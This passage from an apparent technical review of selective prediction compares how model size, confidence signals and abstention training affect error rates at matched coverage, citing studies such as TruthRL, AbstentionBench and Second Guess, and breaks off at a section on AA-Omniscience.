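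The PubMedQA results without the entailment model suggest a different reason. In that version, every question gets the verdict "maybe" with the same minimal confidence, so the threshold can only keep all the answers or none, and the risk is 82.5% whenever the system answers. The AURC should therefore be 0.825, but the published figure is half of that, 0.413. The published risk at 80% coverage is 66.0%, which is 0.8 × 82.5%. That risk lies on a straight line from zero risk at zero coverage to 82.5% at full coverage, and 0.413 is the area under that line. The calculation therefore seems to assign zero risk to a system that answers nothing, and to draw a line from there to the first real operating point.

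If the first real operating point has coverage c₁ and risk r₁, and the true risk below it is about the same, the line cuts a triangle from the area:

missing area ≈ c₁ × r₁ / 2

For the two systems that are always wrong, r₁ is 1, and the missing areas of 0.157 and 0.167 imply first operating points at about 31% and 33% coverage. Both have the same risk at every coverage, but their published areas differ by 0.010 because the lowest coverage their confidence scores allow is different.

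The same error could account for the whole spread on PubMedQA. If one model's first operating point is at 30% coverage with a risk of 50%, its AURC is too low by 0.075. The size of the error depends on how many answers share the highest confidence scores, which can vary between models. The risks at 80% and 90% coverage in the main PubMedQA results are safer to use, because a line from zero would put them below the full-coverage error and all of them are above it.

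### What the study still supports

Some reduction in risk at low coverage is probably real. GPT-5.2's area on PubMedQA is 0.186 below its full-coverage error. The missing triangle could explain all of that only if the first operating point were at about 57% coverage, assuming the risk there was still 65%. That is possible, but 57% is much higher than in the two cases that can be checked. For FLAN-T5-large, the area is only 0.051 below the full-coverage error, which the triangle could easily explain. The weaker model may therefore gain more from strict abstention, as the authors claim, but the table can't confirm this because it gives no risks below 80% coverage.

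The PubMedQA results also show that a larger language model does not necessarily help when a fixed program judges the evidence and the language model only prepares the conditions. FLAN-T5-large beat GPT-5.2 by 21 points, more than four times the standard error for a difference on 200 questions. Leaving out the conditions also improved the results of both larger models tested without them. Someone building such a system should first check whether splitting the question improves the results.

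None of this shows whether a small model can match a large one when each gives its own answers. Testing that would require every model to give a verdict and confidence on the same evidence. A later section covers several studies that compare models on supplied evidence, including *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026). The abstention study's advice to report risk together with coverage holds regardless, since it does not depend on the study's results. The study's code is also public, so other researchers can check the SciFact labels and recalculate the areas.

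## What happens when only the size of the model varies?

Larger language models are generally more accurate than smaller ones from the same family, and abstention rarely closes this accuracy gap. Whether it narrows the gap depends on the test and the confidence signal, because some signals rank answers better in larger models while others work about equally well at every size.

### Stated confidence from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters

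Shen tested eleven open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters: five sizes of Qwen2.5, three of Llama 3 and three of Gemma 3. The models took two multiple-choice tests, ARC-Challenge on science and TruthfulQA on common misconceptions. For each question, a model chose an option and stated its confidence from 0 to 100 in a single reply, which gave 25,168 predictions in all. The original TruthfulQA data always listed the correct option first, so a model that favoured the first letter would have scored too high. After Shen shuffled the options, always choosing the first letter was correct only 24.8% of the time.

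Accuracy rose with size in every family on both tests. For Qwen2.5 on ARC, it rose from 33.7% at 0.5B to 91.8% at 14B. Stated confidence hardly changed, with a median between 80% and 100% for every model on both tests. Even Qwen2.5-0.5B was this confident on TruthfulQA, where its accuracy was 22.4%, below the roughly 26% expected from random guessing. Larger models were better calibrated because their accuracy was closer to the confidence that models of every size stated, not because they were more cautious.

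Stated confidence was also poor at ranking answers. For models below 2B parameters, the error-detection AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.53, about chance. The highest value was 0.655, for Qwen2.5-14B on ARC. Higher accuracy did not always come with better ranking. Gemma3-12B got 89.2% of ARC right with an AUROC of 0.509, but only 67.1% of TruthfulQA right with an AUROC of 0.640.

The formula of Traub and colleagues for the errors that a signal saves, (AUROC − 1/2) × e(1 − e), shows what this means for the gap between sizes. For Qwen2.5 on TruthfulQA, it gives:

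| Size | Accuracy | AUROC | Average share of wrong answers with random withholding | Reduction from using stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 22.4% | 0.477 | 38.8% | −0.4 points |
| 1.5B | 42.9% | 0.495 | 28.6% | −0.1 points |
| 3B | 59.0% | 0.537 | 20.5% | 0.9 points |
| 7B | 69.2% | 0.581 | 15.4% | 1.7 points |
| 14B | 78.5% | 0.629 | 10.8% | 2.2 points |

The larger models make fewer errors to begin with, and abstention also removes more of their errors. The average gap in error rate between the 3B and 14B models grows from 9.8 points when answers are withheld at random to 11.0 when they are withheld based on stated confidence. The pattern is less clear on ARC, where abstention lowers the error rate by 1.0 point for the 3B model, 0.8 for the 7B and 1.2 for the 14B, so the gap between the 3B and 7B models narrows slightly.

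### Which models earn a guarantee

An operator needs to know that a threshold will keep the risk within a limit on future questions as well as on the test. Shen calculates a guarantee from 200 held-out questions with the Clopper-Pearson bound, a standard way to put an upper limit on a proportion estimated from a small sample. Suppose a threshold lets n answers through and k of them are wrong. The bound is the risk R that solves

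P(k or fewer errors in n answers, if the true risk is R) = δ

If δ is 5%, the true risk is below the bound for at least 95% of possible samples. The procedure tries every distinct confidence level as a threshold and keeps the lowest one whose bound is within the limit. Because trying many thresholds makes it more likely that one passes by luck, Shen divides δ by the number of levels.

The test is strict. The models used about 20 confidence levels on average. With that many, a model that answers all 200 questions meets a 20% risk limit only if it makes at most 24 errors, an observed risk of 12%. To meet a 10% limit, it can make at most 8 errors, or 4%.

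Of the 22 combinations of model and test, three met the 20% limit:

| Model and test | Full-coverage error | Certified coverage | Risk at that coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B on ARC | 8.2% | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B on ARC | 12.1% | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B on TruthfulQA | 21.5% | 43.6% | 14.2% |

None met the 10% limit. On ARC, both models had error rates well below 20% without abstaining, so their certificates are due to accuracy. Abstention brought a model within the 20% limit only on TruthfulQA, and only by withholding many correct answers. By the formula for r(c), about 27% of the answers that the 14B model withheld there were wrong, nearly 6 points more than if it had withheld answers at random. The gap between the 7B and 14B models would narrow at this coverage only if more than about 36% of the 7B model's withheld answers were wrong.

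A reliable model can fail to get a certificate. Gemma3-12B was wrong on only 10.8% of the ARC test questions at full coverage, yet it did not qualify for the 20% limit. The rule with 20 levels allows at most 24 errors in 200 held-out questions, and a model with a true risk of 10.8% would exceed that in about one sample in four. More held-out questions would make such failures rarer.

A certificate also applies only to questions like the ones used to obtain it. When Shen applied thresholds from ARC to TruthfulQA, all five models tested exceeded the 20% limit, Qwen2.5-14B by 1.3 points and Gemma3-4B by 30.6.

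### Ranking under other confidence signals

Small models can rank their answers much better than their stated confidence suggests. In the tests above, stated confidence gave Llama 3.2 3B an AUROC of 0.533 on ARC and 0.468 on TruthfulQA. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, semantic entropy gave the same model 0.884 on TriviaQA and 0.688 on a set of medical questions. The tests differ, but even 0.688 is higher than any AUROC that stated confidence achieved at 14B.

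Research on whether larger models are better at recognising their own errors goes back at least to 2022, when Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues tested four models from 800 million to 52 billion parameters in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They measured each model's P(True), the probability it assigns to its own answer being correct. Self-evaluation improved with size on almost every task. Answers with a P(True) above 50% were more accurate than a model's answers overall, and this advantage grew with size. The share of answers above that threshold could differ between models, so this was not a comparison at equal coverage.

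However, Kadavath and colleagues also found that models of every size could more easily tell right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from a smaller model. So although a larger model may be a better judge, its errors may also be harder to spot. Its ranking improves only if the first effect is stronger.

Later work supports the 2022 result for P(True). *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs* (Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models that answer questions about images, three sizes from each of four series. The average AUROC was as follows.

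| Signal | 2B | 7B to 8B | 26B to 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Kernel language entropy | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Highest token entropy | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

Kernel language entropy is a variant of semantic entropy that measures how similar ten sampled answers are instead of sorting them into groups. The token signal uses the point in the answer where the model was least certain of the next token. Neither improved much with size. An evaluator who used P(True) would therefore conclude that larger models are better at detecting their errors, while one who sampled answers would find almost no difference. Stated confidence remained poor at every size, with 80.7% of the usable replies giving the maximum value.

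Larger models could answer more questions within a risk limit even when the uncertainty signal ranked their answers no better. From the 8B to the 26B version of InternVL2, the AUROC of kernel language entropy fell slightly, from 0.77 to 0.75, but coverage at a 20% risk limit rose from 37% to 53%. Seifi and colleagues attribute such gains mainly to higher accuracy. Even a perfect signal would allow a coverage of only a/(1 − r), where a is full-coverage accuracy and r is the risk limit, so a model that is right 60% of the time could not exceed 75% coverage at 20% risk.

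Results for text are similarly mixed. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (2026) compares four sizes of Qwen3 on CSQA, a test of common-sense questions. From the 0.6B model to the 8B model, the AUROC of perplexity, a measure based on token probabilities, rose only from 0.546 to 0.587, while that of the study's best method rose from 0.589 to 0.669. *GENUINE* (2025) reports that a larger Llama 2 model improved the AUROC only marginally on TriviaQA and on CoQA, a test of conversational questions.

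Models that reason at length before answering show a similar pattern. *SELFDOUBT* (2026) estimates a model's confidence by comparing how often hedging and self-checking appear in its written reasoning. The AUROC of this estimate rose from 0.775 for Qwen3-4B to 0.841 for GPT-OSS-120B, while semantic entropy improved less steadily. The two models come from different companies, so they differ in more than size.

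Some measures improve with model size but do not show whether larger models are better at ranking their answers by how likely they are to be correct. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) plots models' average uncertainty against their accuracy and concludes that larger models tend to be better calibrated. Average uncertainty over a whole test does not show whether a model was more uncertain about the answers it got wrong.

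Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, use a score that depends on both ranking and calibration. The score is the payoff under the penalties that Kalai and colleagues proposed, averaged over all confidence targets. A correct answer with stated confidence s gets s points, and a wrong one gets s + ln(1 − s), which is −2.0 at 95% confidence and −3.6 at 99%. Among twelve models, the larger and more accurate ones tended to score higher. But on AIME, a mathematics competition, GPT-4o scored far below the smallest Mistral model despite being more accurate, because it was much more confident in its wrong answers. Recalibration can change this score without changing any model's risk at a given coverage, so a larger model's better score does not show that it has lower risk at equal coverage.

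### How the choice of signal changes the gap

*Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models from three families on five multiple-choice tests. It used two signals, the probability that the model assigned to its chosen option and a probe that follows how the model's internal representation builds up from layer to layer. From these results, the table gives the AURC of the smallest model in each family minus that of the largest, multiplied by 100, first with option probability and then with the probe.

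| Family | MMLU | CosmosQA | HellaSwag | HaluDial | HaluSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 3B and 70B | 26.9 → 13.8 | 5.9 → 5.4 | 28.9 → 29.0 | 36.2 → 30.2 | 20.7 → 24.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B and 72B | 9.3 → 9.6 | 1.9 → 2.9 | 4.1 → 4.8 | 7.1 → 10.3 | 4.8 → 11.9 |
| DeepSeek, 7B and 67B | 23.1 → 21.3 | 5.8 → 6.0 | 22.9 → 17.9 | 19.1 → 17.8 | 12.2 → 18.0 |

The large model has the better AURC in all 15 comparisons, whichever signal is used. The probe narrows the gap in six and widens it in nine, though sometimes only slightly. The biggest change in favour of a small model is on MMLU, where option probability ranked Llama 3.2 3B's answers very badly and the probe halved the gap. On HaluSum, a test based on summaries, the probe helped every large model more than the small one from its family.

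A poor signal can rank a smaller model above a larger one. With option probability, Qwen2.5-14B had a better AURC than Qwen2.5-72B on HellaSwag (3.1 against 4.6) and HaluDial (16.0 against 17.0). With the probe, the 72B model was better on both datasets.

### Do weaker models gain more from abstaining?

*Second Guess* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) makes the best case for small models. Its method gives the model a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with "I don't know" as an extra option, and withholds the answer if the model's choice changes. Most changes were from one ordinary option to another, and the models rarely chose "I don't know". The method needs only two short calls and no access to probabilities, which suits small models on phones and other devices.

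Composite risk is the share of questions on which the system gives a wrong answer or withholds a right one. Across four models of 2B to 8B parameters and four tests, it fell on average from 40.3% to 29.4%, and it fell most where the model had been least accurate. Llama 3.1 8B got 32% of SuperGPQA's graduate-level questions right, and its risk on that test fell by 26 points. Risk did not fall for Qwen3 4B on CommonsenseQA, where the model got 86% of the questions right.

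However, composite risk is the complement of classification quality, which can favour the less accurate of two models. If a model is wrong more than half the time, even withholding answers at random lowers its composite risk. On SuperGPQA, the method withheld 46 of Llama's 100 answers, 36 of them wrong, which lowered composite risk by 26 points. Withholding 46 at random would have caught about 31 wrong answers and 15 right ones, lowering it by about 17 points.

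The gain over random withholding, d − e, avoids this problem. Calculated from the published counts and averaged over the four models, it is smallest on the hardest test:

| Test | Accuracy before abstention | Coverage | d − e | Fall in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 79% | 86% | 33 points | 6 points |
| QASC | 69% | 84% | 29 points | 6 points |
| MMLU-Pro | 54% | 65% | 27 points | 14 points |
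| SuperGPQA | 38% | 48% | 9 points | 9 points |

The risk dropped more on the two harder tests because the method withheld many more answers there. On SuperGPQA, it withheld over half of the answers but chose which ones to withhold only slightly better than chance. The method is useful, but the figures do not show that less accurate models are better at identifying their errors.

The average improvement in composite risk does not show an effect of model size either. It was 11.5 points for the 2B model, 9.8 for the 4B, 12.5 for the 7B and 9.5 for the 8B. The four models come from different developers, and each answered only 100 questions per test.

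### Questions that have no answer

Any model, however much it knows, should abstain on questions that lack essential information or rest on a false premise. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects more than 35,000 such questions from 20 datasets. In one, a dog's owner states the dose per kilogram and asks how much medicine the dog needs, without giving its weight. The main measure is abstention recall, the share of these questions on which the model declines to give a definite answer.

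Averaged over the datasets, abstention recall hardly changed between Llama 3.1 models of 8B, 70B and 405B. Higher accuracy did not reliably bring better abstention. Accuracy and abstention rose together on school mathematics problems with missing information, but the more accurate models abstained less on questions about events after their training. A language model judged the replies and agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so the evaluation could have missed small effects of size.

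This result is compatible with better ranking in larger models. AbstentionBench measures each model at its native operating point, and a model can have a useful confidence signal but still answer nearly everything. For example, *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that the internal states of large reasoning models indicate when a problem cannot be solved, but their replies do not. A threshold on an internal signal might therefore detect unsolvable problems that the models' replies don't flag.

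Training had a clear effect at a fixed size. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two models, of 32B and 70B, with versions trained further for reasoning. The reasoning-trained versions had 24% lower recall on average. They often invented the missing information and gave a definite answer even when their written reasoning expressed doubt. Longer reasoning improved accuracy but generally reduced abstention further. By contrast, a fifty-fold increase in size, from 8B to 405B, had almost no effect.

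### Separating size from training and compression

Models of different sizes usually differ in other ways too. The Llama models that Shen tested come from two releases, 3.2 for the 1B and 3B models and 3.1 for the 8B. Kadavath and colleagues came closer to isolating size because they trained their own models, all on the same amount of text, and mostly tested them before any further training as assistants. The probabilities from models with that further training were badly calibrated, though a single temperature adjustment largely corrected this.

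A newer generation of models can matter as much as a large increase in size. Seifi and colleagues measured the coverage possible at 20% risk, averaged over three signals. Replacing InternVL2 with InternVL3.5 at 8B raised this average from 36% to 52%, while going from 7B to 72B within Qwen2-VL raised it from 44% to 58%. Differences between families can be just as large. With Eusebi and colleagues' probe, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.3-70B had the same AURC on MMLU, 14.9, although the Llama model did much better on the other four tests.

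Earlier research on image classifiers is a reason for caution about treating size as the cause. In 2019, Ding and colleagues published what they describe as the first study of model complexity and uncertainty, and found that selective prediction performance changed considerably with complexity. But they measured performance with the AURC, which also depends on accuracy. Galil and colleagues later compared 523 classifiers using the AUROC and found almost no overall correlation between ranking and accuracy (0.03).

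Within families, the correlation between AUROC and the number of parameters could be strong in either direction. It was 0.77 for DLA models and −0.79 for XCiT models. For XCiT models trained by distillation, in which a model learns from another model's outputs, it was 0.35. Galil and colleagues also found that distillation almost always improved AUROC, even when the teacher model ranked its own answers poorly. Developers distil many small language models from larger ones, so a comparison of sizes may partly measure the effect of distillation.

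Compression is harder to rule out. Shen ran the models on a laptop by using quantised versions, which store each parameter with fewer bits. All eleven models used the same software's default compression, so the study cannot show whether quantisation harms small models more than large ones.

*Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) tests two quantised 3B models on TriviaQA, but leaves the same question open. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.691 for Llama 3.2 and 0.892 for Qwen2.5, a large difference between models of equal size. But Llama got only 12 of 200 questions right and Qwen only 5, so the figures are very uncertain. The same Llama model got 64.2% of TriviaQA right in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*. Quantisation alone probably cannot explain the gap between 64% and 6%, so the prompts or the grading likely differed as well. To isolate the effect of quantisation,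 an evaluator would have to run each size at full and reduced precision with the same questions, prompts and grading.

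## What changes when the model stays the same and the abstention policy varies?

The effect of the abstention policy is easier to isolate than that of size, because researchers can change how one model abstains and compare the results at the same coverage. In such experiments, replacing a poor confidence signal with a good one can lower the error rate by more than 20 percentage points. When the signal is already good, training the model to abstain helps further mainly by improving its answers, not its decisions about when to abstain.

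### How researchers train a model to abstain

*R-Tuning* (2023), an early method, first checks which training questions the model answers correctly. It then trains the model to give the correct answer to every question and to add that it is sure if its original answer was right, or unsure if it was wrong. Evaluators count "unsure" as an abstention.

Newer methods use reinforcement learning. The model writes several replies to each question, a grader scores them, and training makes the replies that score above the group's average more likely. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a correct answer +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1, so the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 50%.

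*UCPO* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out a weakness of fixed rewards. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0.8 and a wrong answer 0. If seven of eight replies are right and one abstains, the average is 0.975, so training discourages the abstention because it scores below average. If seven are wrong and one abstains, the average is 0.1, so training strongly encourages the abstention. In the paper's mathematics tests, fixed rewards of 0.5 or more led Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to abstain on almost everything. The paper's alternative method, also called UCPO, scores abstentions separately from answers and adjusts the incentive according to how often the model is right, wrong or unsure on each question.

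### Abstention training against a simple threshold

In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues compared all three methods with selective answering at matched coverage. Selective answering leaves the model unchanged and withholds its least confident answers. The researchers had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer short factual questions from memory, using TriviaQA, PopQA and Natural Questions.

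The table shows the average risk over the nine combinations of model and test. Every system except the one in the first row has the same coverage as TruthRL, 56% on average. The first three values are calculated from the published rejection precisions and the formula for r(c), and the others are as published.

| System | Average risk |
|---|---|
| Original model, answering everything | 54.9% |
| Original model, token probability | 54.5% |
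| Original model, P(True) | 38.2% |
| Original model, semantic entropy | 31.3% |
| Original model, probe | 31.5% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% |
| Model trained for accuracy, semantic entropy | 27.4% |
| Model trained for accuracy, probe | 26.0% |

TruthRL's risk is 28 points below the original model's full-coverage error. Using semantic entropy to decide when the original model should abstain lowers its risk by 24 points without any training, so TruthRL's risk is 4.4 points lower than that.

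To find where those points come from, Zhang and colleagues used their formula for separating the effect of better answers from that of better withholding. Average rejection precision was 59.47% with token probability, 74.84% with P(True), 84.64% with semantic entropy and 84.29% with TruthRL. TruthRL was therefore no better at choosing which answers to withhold than semantic entropy, a check based on ten extra samples.

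TruthRL's advantage came from improving the answers themselves. Training corrected more answers than it made wrong in all nine combinations, for an average net gain of 5.07% of the questions answered. On TriviaQA, for example, the TruthRL version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 727 of every 1,000 questions, with a net gain of about 45 correct answers. This lowered the risk by 6.1 percentage points.

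Token probability was almost useless here, and on PopQA it was worse than withholding answers at random for both Qwen models. The models reasoned step by step before answering, so the probability of the final words probably reflected how well those words fitted the reasoning, not whether the reasoning was right. An evaluator who compared TruthRL only with this signal would have credited abstention training with a reduction of almost 28 points.

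### Training for accuracy and selecting afterwards

If abstention training helps mainly by improving answers, an operator could train the model for accuracy alone and use a confidence threshold to decide when it abstains. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. Full-coverage accuracy rose by 2.4 to 5.9 points. They then withheld the least confident answers, using a probe they had refitted to the trained model.

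At matched coverage, the average risk was 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's, 8.1 points lower than R-Tuning's and 9.4 points lower than UCPO's. The lead over TruthRL comes from Qwen3-8B, where it was 5.05 points; on the other two models, TruthRL was 0.3 points better on average. Applying a semantic entropy threshold to the original model worked better on average than either R-Tuning or UCPO.

Accuracy training lowered risk in 81 of 90 comparisons at matched coverage, by 3.55 points on average. The comparisons use every combination of five coverage levels, nine model-test pairs, and two confidence signals. They are not independent, because three of the coverage levels come from versions of TruthRL that answer nearly the same share of the questions.

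There is some evidence that abstention training teaches more than accuracy. With a probe added by Zhang and colleagues, the TruthRL version of Qwen3-8B sometimes did better at low coverage than the model trained for accuracy. The difference varied between tests, and on TriviaQA the two models' curves largely overlapped.

Accuracy training can also damage the confidence signal. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it often lowered the AUROC of every signal except the refitted probe. Luo and colleagues found cases in which this damage outweighed the improvement in the answers. They trained Qwen2.5-7B for accuracy on mathematics and selected answers by stated confidence. At 25% coverage, accuracy rose from 61.5% to 70.7% on mathematics but fell from 51.1% to 43.9% on other subjects.

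Luo and colleagues also trained the model to rank its answers. The reward for a correct answer and the penalty for a wrong one both increase with the answer's confidence rank. On questions that require combining several facts, accuracy at 25% coverage was 42.0% after accuracy training and 63.2% after ranking training, although the two versions had similar accuracy at full coverage. After accuracy training, the model was almost equally confident in its right and wrong answers, so better ranking could help a lot.

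A better ranking does not guarantee useful coverage. Luo and colleagues applied the same model to medical exam questions, where its accuracy was 57% to 59% at full coverage. When they set a target accuracy of 75%, the model reached 78.9% but answered only 3% of the questions.

### A better signal or a better answerer?

A better signal helps more when the old one was poor. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, switching from token probability to semantic entropy lowered the average risk by 23 points, while switching from P(True) to semantic entropy lowered it by 7. Switching from semantic entropy to a probe made no difference. Accuracy training lowered the average risk by a further 4 points with semantic entropy and 5 with a probe.

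An operator who relies on token probability or stated confidence should therefore improve the signal first, which is also cheaper because it doesn't require retraining the model. After that, improving the model's answers is the more promising way to lower the risk.

Differences in knowledge can matter more than either effect, even between models of similar size. On TriviaQA at 74% coverage, with semantic entropy used for both models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had a risk of 22.9% and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a risk of 7.1%. The gap was smaller than at full coverage (16 points, down from about 20), but the ratio of the two risks was higher (3.2, up from 2.1). Training the Qwen model for accuracy and using a probe reduced its risk to 18.4%. This was a large improvement, but it did not make up for the difference in knowledge, as the risk was still more than twice that of the untrained Llama model.

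### Why policy effects look larger at native coverage

Studies of abstention training usually compare models at each one's default coverage, so the measured effect includes the benefit of answering fewer questions. Wei and colleagues report the share of all questions that a model answers correctly and the share it answers wrongly, which add up to its coverage. The table gives their averages for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct over four tests without supplied documents. The middle row shows what would happen if the original model withheld answers at random until its coverage matched TruthRL's.

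| System | Coverage | Correct | Wrong | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 84.1% | 22.7% | 61.4% | 73% |
| Original model, random withholding | 31.5% | 8.5% | 23.0% | 73% |
| TruthRL | 31.5% | 18.6% | 12.9% | 41% |

TruthRL reduced the share of wrong answers by 48.5 points, but withholding answers at random would account for 38.4 of them. The remaining 10.1 points are a real improvement, also reflected in the lower risk. The figures don't show how much of this improvement required training, because the original model had no confidence threshold. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, a threshold on semantic entropy accounted for most of the reduction in risk.

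Accuracy on answered questions can also mislead because it does not reflect coverage. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Zeng and colleagues raised this accuracy from 22.6% to 36.0% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but the model's F1 score, which also penalises excessive abstention, fell from 22.6 to 17.2.

### Policies that are hard to control

Zhang and colleagues tested whether training can set a model's coverage by training versions of TruthRL with rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 for abstaining. Under these rewards, a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 25%, 50% and 75%, respectively, so coverage should fall considerably as the reward rises. But in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset, coverage varied by less than 5 percentage points. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, the three versions answered 73.9%, 72.7% and 72.7% of the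 questions.

Training can also end with a model that abstains on nearly everything. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) attributes this to the loss of two forces that could reverse it. When almost every sampled reply is an abstention, the replies earn the same reward, so training doesn't favor any of them over the others. The usual penalty for drifting away from the original model also loses its effect.

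Moon's November 2026 study shows that a learned abstention policy can be fragile. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on about 2,300 trivia questions. The prompt stated a threshold of 0.5 or 0.9, and the model learned to answer only when its recalibrated P(True) exceeded that threshold. Additional training examples had no threshold and always required an answer.

At a threshold of 0.75, which was not in the training data, the trained model answered 1% of the questions. When Moon added the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words", it answered 93% to 94%. The added sentence does not mention confidence or the consequences of errors. The model also answered fewer questions at a threshold of 0.3 (17%) than at 0.5 (31%), although a lower threshold should lead to more answers.

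Training on four thresholds instead of two put the coverages in the right order, but the same sentence still raised coverage to 93%. The failure may be partly specific to this model, since the same method worked better on Qwen2.5-7B. At the unseen threshold of 0.75, Qwen2.5-7B scored higher than it would have by always abstaining.

Moon's tests of untrained models help to separate a prompt's effect on how many questions a model answers from its effect on which ones it answers. A threshold on recalibrated P(True), applied outside the model, gave 46% coverage at 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. The prompt line that allows only an answer or "I abstain" kept coverage between 7% and 9%. At the same coverage and on the same answers, P(True) was only 2 to 4 points more accurate, a difference within the margin of error, so the models' own choices of which questions to answer were not clearly worse.

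### Do the gains survive a new dataset?

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (October 2026) tests two alternatives to a baseline filter on Qwen3-14B. The filter releases an answer if its calibrated P(True) is above a threshold of 0.65 or 0.85. One alternative uses reinforcement learning to train the model to abstain. The other keeps the model's answers and trains a separate selector, a modified copy of the model, on 8,000 graded answers to judge which answers are correct.

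On TriviaQA, the selector raised average coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered the risk from 23.0% to 14.5%. These averages combine two thresholds and do not compare the systems at equal coverage. At the 0.65 threshold, however, the filter had a risk of 23.0% at 40% coverage, and the selector had a risk of 16.2% at about 41% coverage. Both chose from the same answers, so the selector's risk was almost 7 points lower because it selected better.

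The selector, which learned from the questions and answers themselves, raised the AUROC from 0.779 to 0.852. The extra labels alone did not produce this gain. In a control, the researchers used the same 8,000 labels only to adjust the original P(True) score. This kept the answers in the same order, and the results hardly changed.

Reinforcement learning took 23.7 hours of training, compared with 1.9 for the selector, but gave no consistent benefit. The best of four variants had slightly higher coverage (27.6%) and slightly lower risk (22.1%) than the baseline filter, but scored lower under the penalties. Raising the threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 reduced this variant's coverage by only 2 points, so it still answered about a quarter of the questions with an accuracy near 78%, which is too low for a threshold of 0.85. The baseline filter avoided the resulting loss by releasing only two answers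 at that threshold.

The selector's gains carried over only partly to NQ-Open, a version of Natural Questions. It still ranked answers better than the original score, with an AUROC of 0.787 compared with 0.648. But its confidence, which the researchers had calibrated on TriviaQA, was too high for the new questions. At the threshold of 0.65, at most 35% of the released answers should be wrong. In fact, 45.7% of the selector's released answers and 63.2% of the filter's were wrong, so both scored worse than a system that never answers.

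Some of these errors were grading mistakes, because the grading program accepted only listed wordings. A partial human review found 40 correct answers among those marked wrong on the two tests. After the corrections, the selector's average score on NQ-Open was close to zero, which is the score a model would get by never answering. Better ranking can therefore carry over to a new dataset even when the threshold does not. An operator would need graded examples of the new questions to reset the threshold.

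### Small trained models against much larger ones

In *R-Tuning*, which tested models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, the larger models were more accurate on the questions they answered. But each model could decline different questions, so their coverage could differ. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* that a model with 4 billion parameters can surpass the leading models of the time at estimating its own uncertainty.

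Qwen3-4B-Instruct was trained on mathematics problems to state its confidence in each answer. Each answer scored 1 if correct and 0 if wrong, and the reward was this score minus the squared difference between it and the stated confidence. An earlier attempt used a threshold stated in the prompt, as Kalai and colleagues propose, but this hardly changed the model's abstention.

On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems, the trained model's confidence separated right from wrong answers much better than GPT-5's did. The last column of the table gives the estimated share of all questions that each model would answer wrongly, averaged over all coverages and calculated with the formula of Traub and colleagues.

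| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Average share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, original | 29.1% | 0.715 | 31.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained for accuracy | 36.1% | 0.786 | 25.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained to state confidence | 39.5% | 0.902 | 20.6% |
| GPT-5 | 68.0% | 0.706 | 11.5% |

Confidence training cut the gap between the small model and GPT-5 from 19.5 to 9.1 points, but GPT-5 stayed well ahead because it solved many more problems. The comparison favours the small model in one respect, because Wu and colleagues trained its confidence on mathematics but only prompted GPT-5 to state its own.

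The main comparison averages the number of correct and wrong answers over all confidence thresholds, takes the ratio of the two, and measures how much it improves on the same model's ratio without abstention. It does not compare the models at equal coverage. One version of the small model gained 0.806 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.207 for GPT-5. The small model went from 0.6 correct answers per wrong one to 1.4, and GPT-5 went from 2.1 to 2.6, so GPT-5 was still more reliable.

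The small model might have a lower risk than GPT-5 at low coverage, but the published averages are not enough to tell. It cannot have a lower risk at high coverage, because it gets only 39.5% of the problems right. Above 58% coverage, more than 32% of its answers must be wrong even with a perfect ranking, while GPT-5 has an error rate of 32% without abstaining.

On factual questions, the small model is much further behind GPT-5. Wu and colleagues tested it on SimpleQA without further training, and it got 5.8% of the questions right, while GPT-5 got 43.8%. Its AUROC was 0.704, better than the original model's 0.561 but below GPT-5's 0.838. Even with a perfect ranking of its answers, the small model would be wrong on at least 71% of them at 20% coverage, while GPT-5 would be wrong on about 56% if it withheld answers at random.

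## What do public leaderboards show about size and abstention?

A public leaderboard usually gives one operating point for each model, so it doesn't show how the model would do at another coverage. But that point still limits what the model's error rate could be at other coverages, sometimes narrowly enough to compare two models. On AA-Omniscience, a leaderboard for factual knowledge, some very small models have among the lowest hallucination rates, mainly because they decline most of the questions. At the same low coverage, the leading model would probably make far fewer errors, even if it withheld answers at random.

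### How AA-Omniscience scores abstention

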